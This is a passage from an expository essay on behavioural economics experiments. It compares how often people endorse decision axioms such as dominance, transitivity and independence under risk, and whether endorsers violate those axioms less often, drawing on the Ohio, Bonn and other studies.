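| 90% | $1.80 | $1.80 | $0.80 |

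As this predicts, subjects selected both the axioms and the controls more often when it cost $1 to choose unaided. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that subjects select a rule they consider "always" true when there is no charge and one they consider "mostly" true when there is. The charge therefore makes selecting a rule less informative, but it makes refusing one more informative, because someone who understands a rule and still pays $1 to avoid it must expect following it to leave her worse off.

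### Lower endorsement in Bonn

Fabian Herweg, Svenja Hippel, Daniel Müller and Fabio Römeis ran a modified version of the experiment at the University of Bonn and reported it in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They kept the payment method and four of the axioms but dropped the control axioms and the distractors. They called the axioms "choice assistants", partly because they worried that German students would feel obliged to obey anything called a rule. They gave each drawing a more exact explanation and an example about ice cream.

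The 237 subjects in their main experiment endorsed an axiom in 61% of cases on average. Another 112 subjects, who went through the same first stage before seeing the lotteries in a different format, averaged 64%. The Ohio average for the same four axioms was 85%.

| Axiom | Ohio | Bonn, main experiment | Bonn, further treatment | What subjects saw in Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 83% | 77% | A different drawing |
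| Transitivity | 83% | 68% | 74% | The same drawing |
| Consistency | 85% | 54% | 59% | A different axiom |
| Branch independence | 82% | 40% | 46% | A different drawing |

Transitivity gives the best comparison because it is the only axiom for which both experiments used the same drawing. In the two Bonn groups combined, 70% of subjects endorsed it, 13 percentage points less than in Ohio. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Bonn instructions did not set a stricter standard either. They told subjects to choose the assistants that would make the best decision for them "in every case", which is close to the Ohio wording, "always best for you".

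Herweg and colleagues suspect that the control axioms made the real axioms look better in Ohio. This is plausible because two thirds of the rules there were controls or distractors, so a subject who expected to accept some rules and refuse others could refuse only bad ones. In Bonn, the same subject would have had to refuse a real axiom. But the Bonn subjects could also compare the axioms with an example in their instructions, an assistant that infers from your choice of blue over orange that you would choose blue over green. The instructions pointed out that you may not want to use this assistant.

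The Ohio instructions may also have encouraged endorsement. One example says that if you like black more than grey, you might prefer a mixture of the two to grey alone, and adds that "many people would find this to be a desirable rule". This example resembles the drawing for dominance, though it would have done little for transitivity. Other differences between the studies included the language, the students and the ice cream examples. Neither study varied the control axioms while holding everything else fixed, so we can't tell how much of the 13 points the control axioms explain.

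The high Ohio rates do not seem peculiar to that sample. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people, and again found that people say they want to follow the axioms. Their new experiment tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Bonn experiment left out.

The gaps for consistency and branch independence are 31 and 42 percentage points in the main experiment. Much of this probably comes from what the subjects were judging. For consistency, subjects in Ohio judged the repetition axiom, while those in Bonn judged the much more demanding same-probabilities axiom. The Bonn instructions used almost exactly the Ohio version as an example of an assistant people may want.

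Branch independence is also a stronger requirement in the Bonn version. The Ohio instructions compared a mixture to a spinner wheel. If you imagine the same wheel for both options, the shared part comes up at the same time in both. The Bonn ice cream example uses a coin toss. One sundae has lemon on heads and vanilla on tails, and the other has banana on heads and lemon on tails. Someone who prefers the first must still prefer it when mango replaces lemon in both. Because the shared flavour comes up on heads for one sundae and on tails for the other, she must ignore how the outcomes line up to follow the axiom, much as with Hagen's rearranged tickets in the dispute between Savage and Allais. One could accept the Ohio version and reasonably reject this one.

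The drawings for dominance also differ, but both versions were popular. In Ohio, subjects first chose between two circles. The rule was then to prefer a mixture with more of the chosen circle to one with less. This is dominance if the circles are sums of money, but it requires more than dominance if they are lotteries. For example, someone who prefers $10 for sure to a coin flip for $25 would have to prefer a mixture with 75% of the sure $10 and 25% of the coin flip to one with the proportions reversed. Neither mixture dominates the other, because the first is less likely to pay nothing but also less likely to pay $25. The Bonn explanation uses the standard definition of dominance.

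### Dominance and the fear of regret

Even an exact statement of dominance leaves open which cases a person has in mind when she endorses it. Herweg and colleagues give an example in which she might have a reason to choose the dominated lottery. A random number determines which column of this table applies:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
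| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for Lottery 2, and both otherwise pay nothing. Lottery 1 therefore dominates Lottery 2, and it pays 36 cents more on average (€9.78 against €9.42).

If you choose Lottery 1 and the last column comes up, you get nothing, when you would have had €30 if you had chosen differently. With Lottery 2, the worst disappointment is getting €9 when you could have had €30. In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, avoiding such feelings is a rational motive.

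A simple invented formula shows how regret can reverse the choice. Suppose that missing out on *m* euros feels as bad as losing *m*²/100 euros. Missing €30 then costs €9, missing €21 costs €4.41, and missing €9 costs €0.81. Subtracting expected regret from the average payoffs gives

Lottery 1: 9.78 − 0.20 × 9 − 0.18 × 0.81 ≈ 7.83

Lottery 2: 9.42 − 0.20 × 4.41 − 0.42 × 0.81 ≈ 8.20

so she chooses the dominated lottery. The result depends on large regrets hurting disproportionately. If regret were simply proportional to the amount missed, she would still choose Lottery 1.

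In a 1992 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 42% of 90 subjects chose the dominated lottery in a version with a third of these payoffs, in pounds. When Herweg and colleagues listed only the amounts and their overall probabilities, none of their 112 subjects chose it. Regret could explain this difference, since a plain list does not show what you would have won with the other lottery. But the list also makes it obvious that Lottery 1 is better, while the table requires adding up columns, so the results could also mean that people overlooked the dominance in the table.

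### The general rule and the particular case

Suppose a woman in the Bonn experiment lets the dominance assistant choose for her and later picks Lottery 2 because she fears regret. Before endorsing the rule, she read a general explanation and an example in which a blue sundae contains one scoop of chocolate ice cream if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, while an orange sundae always contains one. Blue is at least as good however the coin lands, so nobody who chooses it can regret not choosing orange. But in two of the four columns of the lottery table, which together have a 38% chance of coming up, the dominating lottery pays less than the other one. She may endorse dominance in general with cases like the sundaes in mind, but reject it for these two lotteries. The first bridging premise, that she means the axiom to cover the case, would then be false.

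She could also deny that she has broken the rule. To her, getting nothing after passing up €30 is worse than just getting nothing. With the regret formula above, the last column of Lottery 1 is worth −€9 to her, while no column of Lottery 2 is worth less than −€0.81. Lottery 1 still has the better chance of an outcome worth at least €9 (62% against 38%). So neither lottery dominates the other once outcomes include regret, and the dominance rule does not tell her which to choose.

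If this defence lets people describe outcomes however they like, no choice can violate an axiom. Someone who takes $4 instead of $5 could say that the larger sum would have made her feel greedy. A claim that someone chose to avoid regret therefore needs support beyond the choice itself, for example that she chooses differently when she knows she will never learn what the other lottery would have paid. Both experiments also stated their rules in terms of money. The Bonn explanation refers to the probability of receiving an amount, and the Ohio subjects were told to consider only money payments. By that wording, a subject who chose inconsistently to avoid regret did violate the axiom she had endorsed, though she might not have endorsed it if she had thought about regret first.

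Regret causes similar trouble for the Bonn version of consistency. Compare a lottery that pays €21 in the first and third columns below with two lotteries that each have a 45% chance of €33:

| | 45% chance | 45% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First €33 lottery | €33 | €0 | €0 |
| Second €33 lottery | €0 | €33 | €0 |
| €21 lottery | €21 | €0 | €21 |

Choosing the €21 lottery over the first €33 lottery risks missing out on at most €12. Choosing it over the second risks getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid €33. In a 1993 experiment by Starmer and Sugden that used a third of these amounts, in pounds, 32% of 90 subjects chose the €21 lottery over the first €33 lottery but chose the second €33 lottery over the €21 lottery. These choices are inconsistent, because the two €33 lotteries have identical probabilities. A person who cares about regret has a reason to reject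 the axiom itself, because it treats regret as irrelevant.

Letting an assistant choose may also change how much regret a participant feels. If the assistant picks Lottery 1 and the last column comes up, the participant loses €30 through a choice she did not make herself, which she may find easier to bear. If so, she could sincerely want the assistant to take Lottery 1 but take Lottery 2 when choosing for herself. The experimenters would count her as an endorser who violated dominance, though she never changed her mind.

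Some researchers avoid part of this problem by asking about particular choices. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. Some choices came in two versions that an axiom requires people to answer the same way, such as a two-stage lottery and the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. If a student answered them differently, the researchers showed both versions on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same option in both or different ones. These students could therefore see what the axiom implied for their own answers before they judged it.

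MacCrimmon's interviews in the 1960s also discussed axioms in terms of particular decisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck preferred general rules for two main reasons. A person who agrees that two particular choices should match may not want all her choices to satisfy the axiom. She may also agree out of embarrassment when an expert points out a conflict, whereas a subject who selected the rule before seeing the conflict is, in effect, taking her own advice. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their question may itself suggest that one ought to be consistent. To weaken this effect, they also let students reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed.

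Nielsen and Rehbeck admit that the general method cannot reliably separate people who reject a rule from people who do not understand it. It can also count too many people as endorsers, since someone may accept a general statement without thinking of the cases where she would want an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that conflicts between a rule and a preference in a particular case are natural, and that a person need not give up either.

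General endorsement is the right place to start in testing Friedman and Savage's argument, because they asked readers to consider the axioms as general principles. But they hoped to predict particular choices. The 83% of Bonn subjects who let the dominance assistant choose for them had seen a general explanation and an example with two chocolate sundaes. They had not yet been asked about a lottery that could pay nothing when the other one paid €30.

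## Whether people who endorse an axiom violate it less

After deciding about the dominance assistant, all the Bonn subjects chose between lotteries on their own. Of those who had endorsed dominance, 52% picked a dominated lottery at least once, compared with 54% of those who had not.

The claim that endorsement predicts adherence could mean that endorsers rarely violate the axiom, or that they violate it less often than other people do. Neither implies the other. If 2% of endorsers and 2% of everyone else violate transitivity, endorsers rarely violate it, but knowing who endorses it does not help predict who will violate it. If the figures are 40% and 80%, knowing this helps a great deal, although endorsers still violate the axiom often.

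Friedman and Savage can conclude that people probably choose as the axioms require only if people who endorse an axiom rarely violate it. To conclude that endorsement is at least some evidence of adherence, they need only show that endorsers violate the axiom less often than people who don't endorse it.

### Endorsers compared with everyone else

In the laboratory experiment in Ohio, each subject had 17 opportunities to violate one of the six axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that subjects who had endorsed an axiom violated it in 30% of their opportunities, while those who had not endorsed it did so in 24%. If endorsement made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight (p = 0.131). The result is no evidence that endorsers violate axioms less often, and weak evidence that they violate them more often. In the online experiment, which tested independence, the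 rates were 42% for endorsers and 39% for others (p = 0.305).

Both p-values were calculated as if every decision were independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Bayle and colleagues make this objection and note that some axioms counted for more than others, since dominance had four questions and branch independence only one. Their reanalysis of the Ohio data gave each axiom equal weight and allowed for some people violating axioms more than others in general. Endorsers again had the higher violation rate, but the difference was still not statistically significant (z = 1.73, p = 0.085). Bayle and colleagues also tested each of the six axioms separately and found no significant difference for any. These separate tests could easily miss a real difference, because only 11 of the 110 subjects had declined to endorse dominance, and between 16 and 20 had declined to endorse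 each of the others.

In their own online experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives, endorsers violated the axiom 18% of the time and others 19%.

| Experiment | Axioms | Endorsers' violation rate | Others' violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, laboratory | Six | 30% | 24% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, online | Independence | 42% | 39% |
| Bonn, main experiment | Four | 41% | 39% |
| Bayle and colleagues, online | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 18% | 19% |

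The Bonn rates are the share of cases in which a person violated an axiom at least once in two opportunities, a slightly different measure from the other rates.

### The Bonn results by axiom

The Bonn data allow a better comparison for each axiom because more subjects there declined to endorse it. The counts below follow from the percentages in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. A negative difference means endorsers violated the axiom less.

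| Axiom | Endorsers who violated it | Others who violated it | Difference in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 102 of 196 (52%) | 22 of 41 (54%) | −2 | −18 to +15 |
| Transitivity | 44 of 162 (27%) | 23 of 75 (31%) | −4 | −16 to +9 |
| Consistency (same probabilities) | 50 of 129 (39%) | 44 of 108 (41%) | −2 | −14 to +11 |
| Branch independence | 41 of 94 (44%) | 54 of 143 (38%) | +6 | −7 to +19 |
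| All four | 237 of 581 (41%) | 143 of 367 (39%) | +2 | −5 to +8 |

The interval in the last row comes from the usual formula for a difference between two proportions:

0.408 − 0.390 ± 1.96 × √(0.408 × 0.592/581 + 0.390 × 0.610/367) ≈ 0.018 ± 0.064

The data are therefore compatible with a violation rate among endorsers anywhere from about 5 points lower to about 8 points higher. This interval is rough because it treats the 948 cases as independent, although 237 people contributed four each. The rows for single axioms avoid this problem because each person appears in them only once, but their intervals are much wider. For example, they don't rule out that people who endorse transitivity violate it moderately less often.

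The pooled interval does rule out a large benefit. Recall the invented endorser who has four steps to get through before an axiom guides her choice. Suppose that her untutored preferences conflict with the axiom in 39% of cases, which is how often the non-endorsers in Bonn violated it, and that she succeeds at each step with probability *s*. Endorsement then lowers her violation rate by

0.39 × s⁴.

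If *s* were 90%, endorsers would violate the axioms about 26 points less often than others. The largest reduction the interval allows is 5 points, which corresponds to an *s* of about 60%. So either endorsers often fail at these steps, or many of them never meant the axioms to cover these lotteries. Endorsers may also have initial preferences that conflict with the axiom more often than other people's do, which would hide any reduction in violations from endorsing it. But it seems odd that people would be drawn to axioms that conflict more with their own preferences.

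### How pooling misleads

In Bonn, endorsers violated three of the four axioms slightly less often than other subjects did, but slightly more often when the four axioms are pooled. The exception, branch independence, explains only part of this reversal. Dominance, which was both the most endorsed axiom and the most violated, makes up 34% of the endorsers' cases but only 11% of the others', so the endorsers' pooled violation rate is based on a harder set of problems.

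Invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose that 100 people consider two axioms:

| | Endorsers who violate it | Others who violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 54 of 90 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Transitivity | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Both together | 59 of 140 (42%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |

For each of the two axioms, people who endorse it have a violation rate 10 percentage points lower than people who don't. Pooling the axioms makes the endorsers' rate look 14 points higher, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

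A simple remedy is to compute the difference for each axiom and then average the four. In Bonn, the average violation rate is then 40.4% for endorsers and 40.7% for others. The difference changes sign but stays close to zero, with a rough 95% interval of 7 points on either side.

Pooling matters more in the Ohio data. Dominance was again the most endorsed axiom and the most violated, and it had four questions. It accounts for 25% of endorsers' opportunities to violate an axiom, compared with 15% of non-endorsers'. If non-endorsers had violated each axiom at the same rate as endorsers, which can be worked out from the published figures, their pooled rate would have been about 27%, compared with 30% for endorsers. Pooling alone therefore produces a little under half of the gap that Nielsen and Rehbeck report. The reanalysis by Bayle and colleagues only partly solves this problem. They reduce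 the influence of dominance by giving each axiom equal weight, but they still assume in their regression that all six axioms are equally easy to violate. Their separate tests for each axiom are therefore more informative, despite the small number of non-endorsers.

### Could poor measurement hide a difference?

Some subjects may have declined help following an axiom because they expected to follow it anyway. If they were right, they would lower the violation rate among non-endorsers. Nielsen and Rehbeck's $1 charge for choosing unaided removes this reason for declining, and they report that it did not change any of their qualitative results.

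Careless subjects are another possible source of error. Someone who answers at random endorses an axiom half the time, which is less often than other people do, so careless subjects are overrepresented among the non-endorsers. They also violate axioms more. A person violates independence, for example, by switching sides between two problems, and someone choosing at random does so half the time. Careless subjects should therefore make the violation rate higher among non-endorsers than among endorsers, even if endorsement has no effect.

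Many subjects in the online experiment by Bayle and colleagues were probably careless or confused, since 51% endorsed the control version of the axiom, compared with 12% in Ohio. A subject who chooses at random violates independence of irrelevant alternatives a third of the time, because she picks one of the two options in the smaller menu with probability 2/3 and then switches to the other with probability 1/2. That is well above the rates in the experiment, which were 18% for endorsers and 19% for the others. Careless answers would also obscure any real difference among attentive subjects, but they would not reverse it. If attentive endorsers violated the axiom much less, the violation rate for endorsers as a group should still have been clearly lower, not just one point lower.

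### How often endorsers violate an axiom

The level of violations among the Ohio endorsers was high. Between 24% and 85% of them violated the axiom they had endorsed at least once:

| Axiom | Opportunities to violate it | Endorsers who violated it at least once | Share of endorsers' opportunities that ended in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 85% | 49% |
| Independence | 3 | 75% | 35% |
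| Consistency (repetition) | 2 | 46% | 28% |
| Transitivity | 3 | 43% | 15% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 1 | 24% | 24% |

The last column divides the number of violations that Nielsen and Rehbeck count by the number of opportunities endorsers had. The two columns of percentages rank the axioms differently. Branch independence has the lowest share of people who violated it at least once, but endorsers violated transitivity less often per opportunity. If a person violates an axiom with probability *v* each time, independently, then the probability that she violates it at least once in *k* opportunities is

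1 − (1 − v)ᵏ.

For branch independence, *v* is 0.24 and *k* is 1, so the formula gives 24%. With four such questions, it would give about 67%.

Treating violations as independent of one another is a strong assumption, because one unusual choice can produce several. Bayle and colleagues explain that in the questions on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same two lotteries appeared in several menus of three, but subjects chose between just those two only once. A subject who made a mistake in that one choice could violate the axiom several times. If violations were independent and occurred at a rate of 17%, about 53% of endorsers would have violated the axiom at least once in four opportunities, but only 38% did.

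The table shows that 90% of subjects endorsed dominance and that most of those subjects violated it. This doesn't establish that popular axioms are the hardest to obey, because the questions for one axiom may have been harder than those for another. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against comparing their violation rates across axioms.

In Bonn, participants had two opportunities to violate each axiom. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would have a 75% chance of violating each of dominance, consistency and branch independence at least once. The chance for transitivity would be 44%, because only two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular. Among endorsers, the rates were 52% for dominance, 39% for consistency, 44% for branch independence and 27% for transitivity. Their choices were considerably more consistent than coin tosses, but so were those of the people who had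 declined to endorse.

### Why these rates say little about everyday choice

None of these levels is an estimate of how often endorsers violate the axioms in everyday life. Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to see how people respond to their own violations, so they chose problems "to maximize axiom violations", taking them from earlier studies that had found violations.

How often people violate dominance depends heavily on the choice problems they are given. In Ohio, 85% of those who endorsed the axiom violated it at least once, compared with 52% in the main experiment in Bonn. When Herweg and colleagues showed the Bonn lotteries as plain lists to 112 other people, none of them violated dominance, whether or not they had endorsed it.

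The new format changed the violation rates for the other axioms too, and not always downwards:

| Axiom | Violated at least once, main experiment | Violated at least once, plain lists |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 52% | 0% |
| Transitivity | 28% | 45% |
| Consistency (same probabilities) | 40% | 27% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 47% |

Both groups decided about the axioms before seeing any lotteries, and their decisions were broadly similar. No one could have predicted from those decisions alone that one group would violate dominance so often and the other never.

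The format was not the whole explanation either. Nielsen and Rehbeck also used plain lists, but their subjects violated dominance more than any subjects in Bonn. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked lotteries for which, as Herweg and colleagues suggest, comparing the lists line by line leads people to the worse option.

### Problems that nobody can fail

Problems drawn at random are the opposite extreme from problems chosen to produce violations. Lim and Strzalecki (2026) prove in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that if the prizes in every lottery come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one no pattern of choices can violate expected utility theory, however many pairs of lotteries a person faces.

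An example shows why. Suppose a computer draws these two pairs:

- $17.42 for sure, or a 60% chance of $31.08 and a 40% chance of $2.65
- $14.96 for sure, or a 50% chance of $9.13 and a 50% chance of $22.70

Expected utility theory can perfectly fit any set of choices between pairs of lotteries if no prize appears twice. Giving every prize in the chosen lotteries a utility of 1 and every prize in the rejected lotteries a utility of 0 makes the expected utility of each chosen lottery 1 and each rejected lottery 0. If the prizes are drawn from a continuous distribution, the chance of an exact repetition is zero. In Allais's problems, all four gambles use the same three prizes, so the utilities that explain a person's first choice also have to explain the second.

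Random pairs of lotteries also almost never test transitivity or independence individually. A cycle of three preferences can occur only if the same lottery appears in more than one pair, and independence constrains only pairs that are related as mixtures. Nearly everyone therefore satisfies both axioms on such problems, including people who have never heard of them and people who would reject them.

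The result depends on three conditions. First, the prizes must not be rounded. Real experiments round them, so prizes can recur, but this may make little difference in practice. Lim and Strzalecki examined choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries. Its creators drew the problems at random. Among 4,741 people who had answered at least two suitable questions, they found nobody who could have violated expected utility theory on the problems they were given.

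Second, the same pair must not come up twice. In choices13k, each person answered each question five times, so she could contradict herself by answering the same question differently. Lim and Strzalecki therefore counted the option she chose most often as her choice.

The third condition is that utility can take any shape. In the example, a person who takes the sure $14.96 and the risky lottery in the first pair gets a higher utility from $2.65 than from $17.42, which is absurd if she likes money. Once utility has to rise with the amount, random problems can catch people out. A single pair is enough if one lottery dominates the other, so the theorem gives no protection against violations of dominance. Economists often require in addition that each extra dollar add less utility than the last, which rules out a taste for risk. The more the theory demands, the more people violate it:

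| What the theory requires of utility | People whose problems made a violation possible | People who violated the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| It rises with money | 2,035 | 414 (20%) |
| It rises with money, by less for each extra dollar | 4,335 | 1,791 (41%) |

The number of questions matters here too. Among all the people who answered two questions, 7% made choices that no increasing utility function could explain, compared with 12% of those who answered three and 15% of those who answered four.

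Everyday choices lie somewhere between Allais's problems and random ones. Shops and insurers use round numbers, and people face some of the same choices year after year, so violations are possible. But few people meet two problems that differ only in a part their options share. If a fraction *f* of the problems a person faces are as treacherous as the Ohio questions on independence, where endorsers violated the axiom in 35% of their opportunities, and the rest cannot produce a violation at all, her overall violation rate is

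f × 0.35.

She violates independence in about 0.3% of cases if *f* is 1%, and in 28% of cases if *f* is 80%. Friedman and Savage's prediction that she will probably comply looks excellent if *f* is 1%. None of these experiments measures *f*, and we can't infer it from a person's endorsement of the axiom.

The difference in violation rates between endorsers and others also depends on the problems. It must be zero when nobody can violate the axiom or when everyone sees the right answer, as with dominance in the plain Bonn lists. It might also be small on very deceptive problems, because endorsing an axiom doesn't help people who fail to notice that it applies. All four experiments used problems that researchers had designed to produce violations, or adaptations of such problems. Endorsement might matter more on problems of medium difficulty, where people who care about the axiom have a fair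 chance of seeing that it applies. The experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives came closest to this middle range, with violation rates below 20%, and it found no notable difference.

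## How people violate an axiom without meaning to

Endorsing an axiom does not help a person who fails to notice that it applies, misjudges what it requires, or presses the wrong button. In 1986, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily the first of these can happen, using two versions of one choice. In both, people draw a marble from a box, and its colour determines what they win or lose. One version used five colours:

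| | White (90%) | Red (6%) | Green (1%) | Blue (1%) | Yellow (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| B | $0 | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

B is at least as good as A for every colour, and all 88 people who saw this version chose it. For the other version, Tversky and Kahneman merged the colours that paid the same amount:

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
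|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

C offers the same chance of each outcome as A, and D offers the same chances as B. Yet 58% of the 124 people who saw the four-colour version chose C, the dominated lottery. A green marble now wins $30 in C and loses $10 in D, so C looks better to anyone who compares the boxes colour by colour.

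### What makes a problem transparent

Tversky and Kahneman had published a similar comparison for independence in 1981, with three groups. The first group chose between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $45, and 78% chose the $30. The second group faced a game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with nothing. They had to choose in advance between the same two options in case the game continued, and 74% chose the $30. The third group was shown only the overall probabilities of the second group's options, a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and 42% chose the $30.

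People's answers hardly changed when they could see that both options shared a 75% chance of nothing, but changed a great deal when that chance was folded into the overall probabilities. Some people who saw only the overall probabilities probably overlooked the shared chance. Others may not accept that the two-stage game is equivalent to the one-stage lotteries. The comparison does not show how many people fall into each group.

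No format makes dominance obvious in every problem. The five-colour table makes it obvious because B is at least as good in every column, but in the Bonn experiment people often violated dominance with a table and never with plain lists. Yet Tversky and Kahneman's four-colour version is close to a plain list, since it gives each amount only once per box, and most people violated dominance there.

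Some lists are much easier. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose between lotteries such as these:

| | Nothing | £10 | £20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Worse lottery | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The worse lottery differs only in moving a 10% chance from £10 to nothing. On two such pairs, just 7% of people violated dominance the first time they saw them. Dohmen and Gerasimou contrast this with experiments in which people divide a budget between two risky assets and routinely choose a dominated combination. They suspect the difference is due to how the problems look. This is plausible, but the comparison is between separate studies with different people and tasks.

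### Choices made one at a time

Most axioms link at least two choices, so noticing a violation also requires remembering the earlier choice and seeing that it matters to the current one. Subjects in the Ohio laboratory made 33 lottery decisions in random order, and only three of the 528 possible pairs of decisions tested independence. A subject determined to obey the axiom would have had to find those three pairs without knowing they existed.

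Experimenters sometimes try to hide the links between questions. Bayle and colleagues tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives, with far fewer questions than in Ohio. They worried that reusing the same two lotteries would reveal the structure, so they varied the amounts from one question to the next.

One might expect people to do better when the linked choices come one after the other. Dohmen and Gerasimou's test of independence allows a rough check. It uses these four lotteries, with prizes in pounds or euros:

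| | 0 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 25% | – | 30% | 45% | – |
| B2 | 25% | 40% | – | – | 35% |
| C1 | 62.5% | – | 15% | 22.5% | – |
| C2 | 62.5% | 20% | – | – | 17.5% |

C1 is a coin flip between B1 and nothing, and C2 is a coin flip between B2 and nothing. Anyone who prefers B1 to B2 should therefore prefer C1 to C2. Every participant faced both choices in each of five rounds. In the first and last rounds, the choice between C1 and C2 came directly after the choice between B1 and B2. In the three middle rounds, the order was random.

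The share of people who violated independence was 32% in the first round, 27% to 28% in the middle rounds and 25% in the last. If seeing the two choices together helped much, the violation rate should have been highest in the middle rounds, but it was highest in the first. People were also new to the task in the first round, which complicates the comparison. Still, a quarter of them violated the axiom in the last round, when they had seen all four lotteries many times and the two choices were next to each other. To notice how the choices were related, they had to recognise that 15% is half of 30%, that 22.5% is half of 45%, and that all the probability removed had gone to the zero prize.

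### Steps between an axiom and its implications

A person who knows that independence applies still has to work out what it requires. Lim and Strzalecki observe that a computer program that checked Allais's two choices directly against the independence axiom would find no violation. The axiom links a choice between two lotteries to a choice between mixtures of them, but all four of Allais's gambles are mixtures, and people are never asked to choose between the lotteries that went into them.

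To find the contradiction, one has to bring in a choice that the person never made, between $500,000 for sure and the lottery L, which pays $2,500,000 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing:

1. She chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2. If she preferred L to the sure $500,000, independence would have required her to choose Gamble 2. So, leaving indifference aside, she must prefer the $500,000.
2. Mix each of these two options with an 89% chance of nothing. The results are Gambles 3 and 4, so independence requires her to choose Gamble 3.
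3. She chose Gamble 4.

Branch independence links the two pairs of gambles directly, without intermediate steps. The same two choices can therefore violate one axiom obviously and another in a way that takes some reasoning to see, although expected utility theory implies both axioms.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that differences of this kind explain why people violate some axioms more than others. They class dominance, independence and branch independence as complex because all three involve mixtures of lotteries. They class transitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and repetition as simple. On their account, people violate complex axioms more and are less able to recognise the violations afterwards. In the Ohio data, dominance and independence did have the highest violation rates, and subjects left violations of the three complex axioms uncorrected more often than violations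 of the others.

Bayle and colleagues offer this interpretation for further testing, and they mention evidence against it. Repetition is arguably the simplest axiom, but subjects violated it more often than branch independence. Violation rates may also depend more on the lotteries than on the axioms. In two of the three transitivity questions, one option was clearly best on both average payoff and risk, so mistakes were unlikely. The repeated questions had options with similar average payoffs but different risks.

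Nielsen and Rehbeck had noticed the pattern for mixtures too, and said they could not tell whether it reflected people's preferences or the difficulty of the axioms. Because they displayed every mixture as an ordinary one-stage lottery, any difficulty would have to lie in seeing how one lottery had been built from another, not in evaluating a lottery with several stages, as Bayle and colleagues' account suggests.

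Dominance fits the account least well. Its violation rate was zero in one Bonn format, 7% in Dohmen and Gerasimou's first round and 58% for the four-colour marbles. Such a wide range means that how hard the axiom is to apply depends on the lotteries on the screen.

### Reflection and understanding

If violations come from failures of reasoning, people who reason more carefully should commit fewer of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this in their online experiment on independence. Participants answered ten questions in the style of the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the tempting one is 10 cents. Participants also answered eight questions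 that tested how well they had understood the experiment.

Participants with higher reflection scores were slightly more likely to endorse independence (a correlation of 0.09) and slightly less likely to endorse its control (−0.08). Both relationships disappeared once Nielsen and Rehbeck accounted for understanding scores. So reflection was related to endorsement mainly because more reflective people tended to understand the instructions better.

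The results were more surprising for participants who had endorsed independence, violated it, and then saw the conflict. People who scored higher on either test were less likely to leave the conflict in place. But compared with the rest, the more reflective participants were more inclined to give up the axiom than to change their lotteries:

| Reflection score | Changed lotteries to fit the axiom | Gave up the axiom |
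|---|---|---|
| Below average | 36% | 17% |
| Above average | 27% | 30% |

Controlling for understanding, each additional correct answer on the reflection test is associated with about 13% lower odds of changing the lottery choices rather than giving up the axiom. This suggests that some careful reasoners violated independence because they disagreed with it in these cases, and had not realized this when they endorsed it. If every violation were a lapse in reasoning, careful reasoners would probably have been the most likely to correct their choices.

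Response times are consistent with another explanation. Participants who later changed their lotteries made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who later gave up the axiom. Fast decisions often indicate strong preferences, so the less reflective participants may have wanted more strongly to follow the rule. They may also have had less confidence in their original choices and accepted the choice it implied without much thought. Nielsen and Rehbeck stress that these are only correlations. The correlations also concern how people responded to their violations. A test of whether poor reasoning causes violations would need to compare how often people with high and low scores commit them.

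### Slips at the moment of choice

A person who understands an axiom can still violate it by clicking on the wrong lottery, misreading a number or losing concentration. To model how many violations such mistakes would cause, suppose that a person's true preferences satisfy every axiom, that she is never indifferent, and that in each choice between two options she picks the one she likes less with probability *e*, independently of her other choices.

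Dominance concerns a single choice, so she violates it with probability *e*. Most other axioms link two choices. If both come out right, she satisfies the axiom. If both go wrong, she also satisfies it, because her answers are then wrong in matching ways. She violates it only when exactly one choice goes wrong:

e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

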